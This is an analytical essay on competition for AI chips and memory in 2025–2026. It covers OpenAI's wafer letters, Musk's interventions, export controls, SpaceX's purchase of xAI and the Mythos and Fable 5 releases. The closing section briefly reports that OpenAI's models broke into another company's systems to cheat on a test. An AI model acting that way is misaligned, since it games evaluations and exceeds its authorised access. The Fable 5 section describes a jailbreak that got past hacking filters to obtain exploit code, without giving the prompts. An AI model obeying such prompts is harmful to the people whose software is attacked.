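Large AI models run on thousands of processors at once. Nvidia designs most of them, while AMD, Google and Amazon design alternatives. A handful of factories, chiefly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make nearly all of these processors.

Each processor also needs memory. A computer's ordinary working memory is called DRAM. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. They place the stack beside the processor so that data travels a shorter distance. Nvidia's B200 processor has 192 gigabytes of HBM. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a developer needs at least six B200s just to hold one copy.

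Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. They print the chips on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across, and cut hundreds of chips from each. A factory that uses more of its wafers for HBM has fewer left for phone and laptop memory. New factories are slow to build. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that a cluster at Yongin had taken nine years, according to Live in the Future's *OpenAI Wants 900,000 Memory Wafers a Month*. Total supply is therefore nearly fixed for a year or two ahead, so when one company gets more memory, others get less.

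### Five different acts

A developer can affect its rivals' supply in at least five ways, which critics often run together.

| Act | Effect on rivals | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Buying capacity for use | Less is left for them, as a side effect | Anthropic's purchases from Amazon, Google and SpaceX |
| Reserving more than one needs | Capacity stays idle that they could have used | The accusation about OpenAI's memory agreements |
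| Asking suppliers or officials to refuse a rival | A named competitor loses a supplier | Musk's reported intervention in the Emirates |
| Declining to sell computing power to a rival | The rival must buy elsewhere | None established; Musk's forecast of no sales to OpenAI comes nearest |
| Proposing chip limits for safety | Everyone covered by the limit slows down | Export controls on China, in part |

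Buying chips to use them is ordinary business, even if it raises prices for everyone. To show that a company hoarded chips, a critic would need evidence that it had a binding claim to more chips than it could plausibly use. A message in which someone at the company hoped that rivals would run short would settle the matter, but none has become public.

### Altman's plan to make more chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that even 1% of that would nearly have doubled the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment. More factories would have meant more chips for OpenAI's rivals too.

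Obsolete objected that the plan contradicted OpenAI's own case for building AGI quickly. A year earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman had argued that if AGI arrived early, the transition would probably be slower and safer because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The overhang is the existing computing power that a developer can use as soon as it works out how to build AGI.

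Altman argued for haste because he thought it better to build the first AI system as good as a human researcher while chips are scarce. If each copy of that system needs ten processors, a world with a million processors can run at most 100,000 copies. A world with 100 million can run 10 million copies, and research could speed up before anyone had learned to control the result. Raising trillions of dollars to make chips plentiful would remove the scarcity that his argument relied on.

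Chips already in use can still add to an overhang, because a company can move them from answering chatbot users to running AI researchers as soon as it has AI researchers worth running. A defender could say that an overhang consists only of idle chips, so abilities will rise steadily if developers put each new chip to work as it arrives, but this overlooks how easily chips can be reassigned. The objection therefore holds against this argument, though not against every reason for building AGI. Altman may have changed his mind about overhangs, and Obsolete invited him to explain if he had.

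OpenAI then sought chips in more conventional ways. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI also designed its own processor, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. It planned to install small numbers at the end of 2026 and many more from 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026). Samsung might make later versions alongside TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*.

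### The letters to Samsung and SK Hynix

On 1 October 2025, Altman met South Korea's president and the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group in Seoul, and Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate (Reuters, *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply*, 2025). Such letters usually don't oblige either side to buy or deliver anything.

OpenAI, SK Group and Samsung all used the figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but they defined it differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the suppliers were "targeting" that many wafer starts, which makes it a production goal. SK Group (2025) described it as OpenAI's demand, qualified it with "up to", and left the actual volumes to "further discussions". Samsung also described it as projected demand and expected to meet part of it together with SK Hynix, according to Sixteen:Nine's *OpenAI and Samsung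 Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (2025).

*Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, quotes Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, as saying that OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029". Taken literally, that is a total for one year, a twelfth of what the companies announced. He probably meant a monthly rate, because SK Group said the figure was more than double the industry's HBM capacity. A yearly total of 900,000 would fall well short of that, since SK Hynix alone could already process about 160,000 HBM wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*. The adviser's date still matters because it put the demand four years away.

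Commentators soon described the forecast as a purchase. Live in the Future wrote that OpenAI had "contracted" for the wafers, though it also listed as a caveat that the letters were not binding supply contracts. The Deep Dive's headline, *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, contains the same contradiction. OpenAI had no obligation to buy and its suppliers had none to deliver, so it had not locked up any supply.

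OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix all had reasons to favor a large forecast. Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025) reported that SK Hynix's shares rose 12%, to their highest in more than two decades. For OpenAI, a large forecast encouraged manufacturers to build factories at their own expense. A South Korean industry source quoted in DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* interpreted the figure as an outlook for the next five to ten years, and analysts in Seoul thought the volume unrealistic in the near term.

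### 40% or 57% of the world's memory

The most widely repeated estimate, that OpenAI would take 40% of the world's DRAM, comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*. The research company TechInsights put world DRAM capacity at 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected it to grow by 8.7% in 2025, to about 2.25 million. OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month would be 40% of that.

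Live in the Future instead estimated the two manufacturers' joint output at about 1.1 million wafers a month and their share of the DRAM market at 70%, which implies a world total of 1.57 million. OpenAI's 900,000 would be 57% of that.

The higher estimate probably uses too low a figure for world wafer output. DRAM market share is normally measured by revenue, and Samsung and SK Hynix sell a lot of expensive HBM, so they likely make less than 70% of the world's wafers. Estimates of their output also vary. Burch gives a joint capacity of 1.3 million wafers in February 2026, which by the same method gives a world total of 1.86 million and a share of 48%.

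Both calculations also divide demand in about 2029 by supply in 2025 or 2026. If world capacity kept growing by 8.7% a year, it would reach about 3.1 million wafers a month in 2029, and OpenAI's share would be 29%. Growth could well be faster. In June 2026 South Korea announced $576 billion of investment, mostly by Samsung and SK, to double the country's DRAM output within five years. Live in the Future credits OpenAI with driving that decision, but also estimates that other large buyers of AI hardware together want at least as much memory as OpenAI.

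### Whether OpenAI asked for more than it needed

Burch tested the figure against OpenAI's building plans. One of Nvidia's racks draws 120 kilowatts and holds 36 circuit boards, each with two B200 processors, so the 10 gigawatts planned for Stargate would power about 3 million boards. She estimated that the HBM on each board takes up 30% of a wafer and the ordinary memory another 20%, so the boards would need 1.5 million wafers in total.

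Burch calculated 3 million wafers, twice the correct number, because she multiplied the figure for a board by the number of processors, and each board has two. OpenAI would receive 10.8 million wafers a year at 900,000 a month, so she concluded that it needed less than 30% of them. The corrected share is 14%. At the announced rate, the manufacturers could supply the wafers for all 10 gigawatts in less than two months.

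OpenAI's plans grew after that. By August 2026 it had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, according to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026), and 虎嗅网 lists another 6 gigawatts from AMD. At Burch's rate, 18 gigawatts need 2.7 million wafers, or three months of the announced supply. Newer processors carry more memory than the B200, manufacturers spoil some chips when stacking them, and data centres also need memory for ordinary servers. Even if these factors tripled the requirement, nine months of that supply would cover equipment that OpenAI plans to install over several years.

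So the announced rate was far more than OpenAI could use for the data centres it had described. The letters didn't commit OpenAI to buying any wafers, though, so this isn't the strong evidence of hoarding that a purchase would have been. Either the number was inflated, or it described a peak that OpenAI might reach if its most ambitious plans came true.

Burch raises a more sinister hypothetical, that OpenAI might have wanted to make memory scarce so that people couldn't run AI on their own phones and laptops and would have to keep paying for it online. She notes that consumer hardware can run models about as good as the frontier models of a year earlier, and that even small models need around 14 gigabytes of memory at full precision, more than most phones have. The threat to OpenAI's sales is therefore real. But she has no document or insider to support the theory, and she calls aggressive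 preparation for future needs the most straightforward reading. The plan would also be expensive for OpenAI, which needs a great deal of memory itself.

Another problem with the idea that OpenAI wanted to deprive rival laboratories of memory is that they get most of their HBM inside processors bought from companies like Nvidia, which have their own arrangements with the manufacturers. DIGITIMES reported a simpler reason for OpenAI to go to the manufacturers directly, which is that it was designing its own processors and would need HBM for them. This explains the letters, but not why they covered so much memory.

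### Prices and orders after the letters

Memory prices soared in the months after the meeting in Seoul. By February 2026, according to Burch, DRAM cost over 600% more than before the rise began. In July 2025 manufacturers and their customers held enough DRAM to last nine and a half weeks, but by early December they had enough for only three. That month Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to concentrate on larger customers.

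Memory prices were already rising before Altman signed the letters. Burch records that Micron raised prices by 30% in September 2025, as the big technology companies settled their data-centre budgets for 2026. The Deep Dive blames the letters for much of the increase, and they probably added to the alarm, because buyers who hear that one company wants 40% of the world's memory will try to order early.

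Better evidence comes from 2026, when memory stayed scarce even after OpenAI scaled back, which suggests that the shortage did not rest mainly on OpenAI's forecast. In March, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand their data centre in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. The Deep Dive took this as a sign that the demand was unravelling, but at Burch's rate the missing 0.8 gigawatts would have needed only about 120,000 wafers, or four days of the announced supply. By late October, Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK Hynix had accounted for its production through 2029, though some of those volumes were still under negotiation (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise another 121% in 2027.

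Some of the cost falls on people who have never used ChatGPT. According to Burch, some personal computers cost $800 to $1,500 more by February 2026 than they had in October 2025. She also cites increases of about 25% in the cost of parts for cheap phones and about 10% for expensive ones.

In November 2026, Jie still described the 900,000 wafers as "a production target, not a binding order". Altman had returned to South Korea on 30 October, as memory supplies tightened, for meetings the next day, which Wang (2026) describes in *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens*. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with Chey. Samsung called the visit a seminar on AI for executives, and neither group announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. The trip casts doubt on the claim that OpenAI had secured 40% of the world's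 memory a year earlier.

### Musk and the data centre in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 OpenAI led a group of American companies that won a deal to build one of the world's largest AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Their local partner was G42, an AI company controlled by a brother of the Emirates' president. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal (Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown, *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*), Musk, then still an adviser to Trump, called G42's officials and warned them that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI.

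CNBC's own source, also unnamed, confirmed that Musk had intervened and used this argument. The source said the announcement was delayed several days while the White House and others dealt with his complaints. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, praised the agreement in a statement to CNBC but did not mention the dispute.

The story fits Musk's public conduct. In January 2025 he had infuriated some of Trump's staff by questioning on X whether Stargate's backers had the money they promised (Fortune, 2025). Trump explained at the time that Musk "hates one of the people in the deal".

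This is the best-supported report of a developer trying to get someone to refuse a rival, but Musk's main aim seems to have been a place for xAI in the project. The headline of The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* includes that condition. Musk might also say that he was only predicting what Trump would do, though the prediction was wrong, because Trump backed the project without xAI. But Musk could lobby the president in person, so his words would have sounded to G42 much like a threat. The episode delayed OpenAI by a few days.

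### Export controls on China

American export controls limit which chips Nvidia and others may sell to Chinese buyers. An AI developer that supports these controls is asking officials to withhold chips from competitors such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, though it may sincerely believe that these companies, or their government, would use powerful AI dangerously.

The controls matter because China makes few advanced chips itself. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 processors in 2026, while the Chinese company Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The American total would be at least 43 times Huawei's. Feith, who argued for strict controls, added that leaders of Chinese AI companies have called the chip shortage their main constraint.

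OpenAI used to support the controls openly, telling the Trump administration in March 2025 that it favoured keeping China under "strict export controls". In October 2026 Politico, citing unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists, reported that OpenAI had gone quiet on the subject just as members of Congress hoped to add new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One aide said the silence was helping Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*.

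OpenAI's published positions also suggest that it has gone quiet on export controls, though this is hard to prove. The framework for federal legislation that it proposed in June 2026 had a single line on strengthening them and did not name China. Stan suggests that OpenAI is silent because Trump is close to Nvidia, which opposes the restrictions, and because OpenAI depends on Nvidia more than it used to. A lobbyist told Politico that there was "no appetite to challenge the president". Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease. If the report is right, OpenAI has stopped trying to restrict its Chinese rivals' chip supply, probably for reasons that have little to do with safety.

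Anthropic, by contrast, supports several of the chip bills, and in September 2026 it left a large technology trade group that wanted to soften them. It risks less than OpenAI would by annoying Nvidia, because Claude also runs on processors designed by Amazon and Google. The controls also don't limit Anthropic's own chip supply, whereas a developer that asked for chip limits purely for safety would presumably include itself.

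Governments can also apply export controls to the companies that ask for them. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. The think tank saw this as a sign that export controls were spreading from chips to AI systems.

### Rivals as suppliers

In November 2026, the largest customer for SpaceX's computing power was Anthropic, one of the main competitors of xAI, which SpaceX owns. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Musk was mocking Anthropic's fears about superintelligence at the time, while accepting its payments.

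Musk would not have let SpaceX sell computing to Anthropic if his priority were to deny it to rivals. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so an owner with more than it can use has a strong reason to rent them out. Other companies also supply competitors. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to computing from Amazon, which develops its own models, and is one of the largest outside customers for Google's processors. OpenAI plans to buy Google's processors too, according to a single unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*.

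These sales narrow the gap between developers, which is dangerous according to Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they also reduce what the supplier loses if a rival succeeds, since a company that earns $15 billion a year from Anthropic does not go bankrupt if Anthropic wins. The sales also give the supplier leverage over the buyer, because a developer that trains its models on a competitor's machines could lose access to those machines when the contract ends.

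On 18 November Musk said SpaceX's outlook assumed no future sales of computing power to OpenAI. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026) reports that he linked this to possible problems with OpenAI's products and to whether its need for computing would grow fast enough. Musk was making a forecast about a customer and did not say he would turn OpenAI away, though given their history he might well do so. He also has an interest in making OpenAI look weak.

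Two days earlier, at a conference held by the news company Semafor, Altman had said that many companies now make AI chips and that all of them are talking to their own suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". For years there had been essentially one supplier, he explained in remarks carried by 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), so anyone planning factory capacity could get a fair idea of demand by asking companies like OpenAI what they expected to need.

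Altman had reportedly told Samsung's managers earlier in the autumn that some of the demand for memory was double-counted (Dobler, 2026, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*). This could happen if OpenAI discussed an order for a million processors with three chip designers, and each asked Samsung to reserve memory for the full million. Samsung would then see demand for three million processors, although OpenAI would buy only one million.

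OpenAI had helped create the confusion. In October 2025 SK Group wrote that SK Hynix would prepare to meet demand of up to 900,000 wafers a month, and Samsung's announcement used the same figure. An investor who added the two figures would have expected OpenAI to need 1.8 million wafers a month.

The suppliers disagreed with Altman about the state of the market. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that demand exceeded supply. Micron had commitments for more than 75% of its shipments in the 2027 financial year and could not see when supply would catch up. SK Hynix said its customers were asking for over twice what it could deliver, but this may overstate demand, since customers who expect to receive half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for double. Some of the demand also depends on the suppliers' own money. Nvidia expected AI laboratories that it supports financially to provide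 about a quarter of its business in the following year.

Altman's warning was about timing. According to Duprey, he thought demand for data centres was solid and would keep growing in the long run, but doubted that supply would match it over shorter periods. He was also a buyer in a sellers' market, where suppliers may accept lower prices if they believe demand is overstated. But if they believe him too readily, they will build fewer factories and memory will stay scarce for longer.

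Even a buyer that cornered the market would struggle to keep its lead while supply was growing. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, a company that bought every AI chip sold in one quarter would own about a fifth of all the computing power sold to date. If it bought nothing more, its share would fall to 8% a year later.

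## Mergers, lawsuits and larger claims, January to August 2026

In February 2026 Musk sold xAI to SpaceX, his rocket company, which gave him a new way to pay for xAI's chips. He listed SpaceX on the stock market in June, a month after he lost his lawsuit against OpenAI. In April Anthropic kept a new model from the public because it was too good at hacking, and critics called the decision advertising. By the end of June, the US government had restricted who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

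### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February. It paid in shares, and the deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted to build data centres in space, where he thought AI developers could avoid the high cost of electricity on Earth. The announcement said the merged companies' mission was to "make a sentient sun", which *xAI Blasts Off* read as a fanciful description of very advanced AI. The same article noted that the merger would make xAI's research easier to finance, and this was probably a more pressing reason for the deal than data centres in space.

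In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, SpaceX called Grok "one of the world’s most advanced frontier models". As evidence, it said Grok had reached frontier level on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, sooner than other leading developers had reported. This measures how quickly xAI caught up, but it doesn't show that Grok was better than its rivals, because a late entrant can hire experienced researchers and use published methods.

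SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Its AI division, which includes the social network X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 17% of the company's revenue. Investors who paid for a leading AI company were therefore paying mostly for its potential.

SpaceX expected to launch its first AI satellites "as early as 2028" and wrote that its plans could require up to a million satellites. It acknowledged that launching them in large numbers would make economic sense only if Starship, its biggest rocket, became fully reusable. Starship had not yet begun delivering payloads to orbit. In an earlier version of the filing, SpaceX had warned that space data centres rely on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Wang (2026), who reported the warning for Reuters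 in April, called it far more cautious than Musk's public statements. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and doing so gives them some protection from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expected to fail.

SpaceX also told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit, abusive or misleading content. Authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used the company's AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of children. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets as a result. Satter, Wang and Dastin had already found this warning in the April draft. SpaceX said the EU's AI Act and new laws in California and New York could also impose costs.

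The investor group SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. A company can rebuild its AI business and still have a strong model, but the complaint is reasonable because buyers of its shares would want to know that its founder thought the rebuilding was necessary.

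Despite the doubts, SpaceX sold shares in June at $135 each, which valued it at $1.77 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading at $2.1 trillion, according to a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026). Musk kept shares with ten votes each, enough to decide any shareholder vote at SpaceX, which now competed with OpenAI. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had opposed giving him that sort of power over OpenAI because they feared he could become a dictator.

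### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 28 April. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a non-profit. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the purpose of that money by creating a for-profit company and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought $150 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). An award of that size would have badly hurt the main competitor of his own AI company.

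Musk's lawyer told the court that Musk and other witnesses had testified that Altman was a liar. OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted control of the company. The founders' emails support this, although Musk had written that his control would be temporary. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI also accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees to create a rival AI business. This was an "unclean hands" defence, under which a person who has behaved wrongly in a dispute may lose the right to a remedy. It could have defeated Musk even if OpenAI had broken its promises to him.

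On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding either question. He had three years to sue, and they found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He filed the case in 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

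Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026), and higher courts seldom reopen such questions.

OpenAI won without proving that it had been faithful to its founding mission, because the jurors never reached the merits of the case, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out. The verdict also left open whether Musk had sued to damage a competitor. The win mattered more for OpenAI's finances, since the company could now prepare to sell shares to the public, as SpaceX was about to do. By late June, however, OpenAI was considering a delay. Swings in SpaceX's share price had unnerved its executives, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

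### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that can let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

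Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

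Some independent experts thought the restriction was right, including Willison (2026), who titled a post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in multi-step simulated attacks.

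Altman called it "incredible marketing". *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that announces it is about to drop a bomb on people and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million. In fact, $100 million was the value of what Anthropic was giving away. OpenAI also had its own programme, Daybreak, that paid for the same kind of search. But Altman had a point about the publicity, because few advertisements could have persuaded so many banks and governments that they needed Anthropic's product.

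By May, security specialists were calmer than governments, and some called the reaction overblown (Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026)). Outside tests also suggested that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). If so, Anthropic had either exaggerated the danger or held back a capability that OpenAI was already supplying.

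The most thorough review of the public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. It separates the ability to find a flaw from the further skill of writing an exploit, which is the code that uses the flaw to attack.

Epoch's analysis supported Anthropic's claim about exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch explained that some testers had found the two models equal because they used an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

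The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were suddenly spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

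The danger was real, though narrower than the headlines about thousands of flaws suggested. Anthropic's motive is still unclear, because a company can worry about a model and also welcome the attention. The best evidence of caution is that Anthropic gave up public sales of its strongest model for two months while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5. It may have given up less than it seems, since the later price suggests that Mythos was expensive to run. Restricting access also had a drawback for safety, because a developer finds fewer of a model's faults when fewer people use it.

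### The government steps in

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of new models before release and ruled out compulsory licences. A week later Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which has filters that block requests for help with hacking.

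Fable 5 was on sale for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. According to *Investor and Informant*, this was the first US export control on a specific AI model.

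The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the flaws were minor and that other models on the market could find them too. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic later tested eight older or cheaper models, including two of OpenAI's and a Chinese one, and all of them could write the same code (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

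Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but other researchers could easily repeat them. Amazon was also unlikely to have intended sabotage. It develops competing models, but it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Even so, the episode showed developers that a report about a rival's safeguards could get that rival's best product taken off the market over a weekend.

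Anthropic was in an awkward position because, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei had called on the government to block dangerous AI only days earlier. Anthropic replied that it still wanted officials to have that power, but under a law with clear and fair procedures, whereas the letter it received had not even explained the concern.

Within two weeks, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI agreed and announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 organisations. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American companies and agencies, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported.

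| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 organisations |
| How long it lasted | 18 days, 12 to 30 June | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July |

The administration never clearly explained whether companies needed its permission. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for a full launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI was formally free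 to refuse, but it had just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, so the request can't have felt very voluntary.

OpenAI complied but wrote that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. Once GPT-5.6 was on general sale, Altman told CNBC that it was 54% more efficient at programming, which put it level with rival models or ahead of them (Quartz (2026)). Developers outside the United States had less to worry about, because Chinese companies were releasing increasingly capable open models, and an American export order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

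In response, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other competitors to draft a common standard for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gives users more than existing tools do, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use, and is easier for other people to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if cheaper models can do the same work. A method that made Fable 5 write attacks on any bank, from a single prompt posted online, would score high on all four. Such a scale could stop officials from treating every jailbreak as an emergency, though they would have good reason to want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

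In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rule that holds back one team changes who is ahead without giving anyone more time for safety. The June order against Anthropic had that effect for two weeks, because OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale. Restricting GPT-5.6 as well made the treatment more even. But the government limited only who could use the models, so both companies could keep developing the next ones.

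### Meta's Muse models

Zuckerberg had hoped Meta would reach the frontier around the end of June. After Llama 4, Meta had started a new model family called Muse. One way to compare Meta with its rivals is a hacking benchmark by the security company Irregular, which measures how often a model completes an entire attack. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Muse Spark scored 0%, according to Meta's safety report.

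Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had prompted OpenAI's "code red" seven months earlier, also scored 0%, so a zero on this test doesn't prove that Muse Spark was weak overall. Artificial Analysis' general ranking is a better guide to overall ability, and Meta was still outside its top three in November 2026.

### Altman on the singularity

In late July Altman declared that AI had entered the singularity (James, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*). The word usually refers to a time when AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or follow what happens. It comes from physics, where a singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. Altman had written in June 2025 that the world was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and his new statement extended that metaphor. He made it about two weeks after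 OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems to cheat on a test.

The claim had some support. Amodei, who has no wish to promote OpenAI, wrote in September that AI had been building the next generation of AI since roughly that summer, according to Parekh. Two fierce competitors are unlikely to have both made up the beginning of recursive self-improvement in their own laboratories, although both benefit when investors believe it.

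Judging by Altman's own timetable, AI had not entered the singularity in the stricter sense of the word in July 2026. In October 2025 he had set March 2028 as OpenAI's goal for a fully automated AI researcher. If that date still held, people would be doing an essential part of the research for another 20 months, and their speed would limit how fast AI could improve itself. AI had probably entered the singularity some time before July 2026 if the word only requires that AI noticeably speed up AI research.

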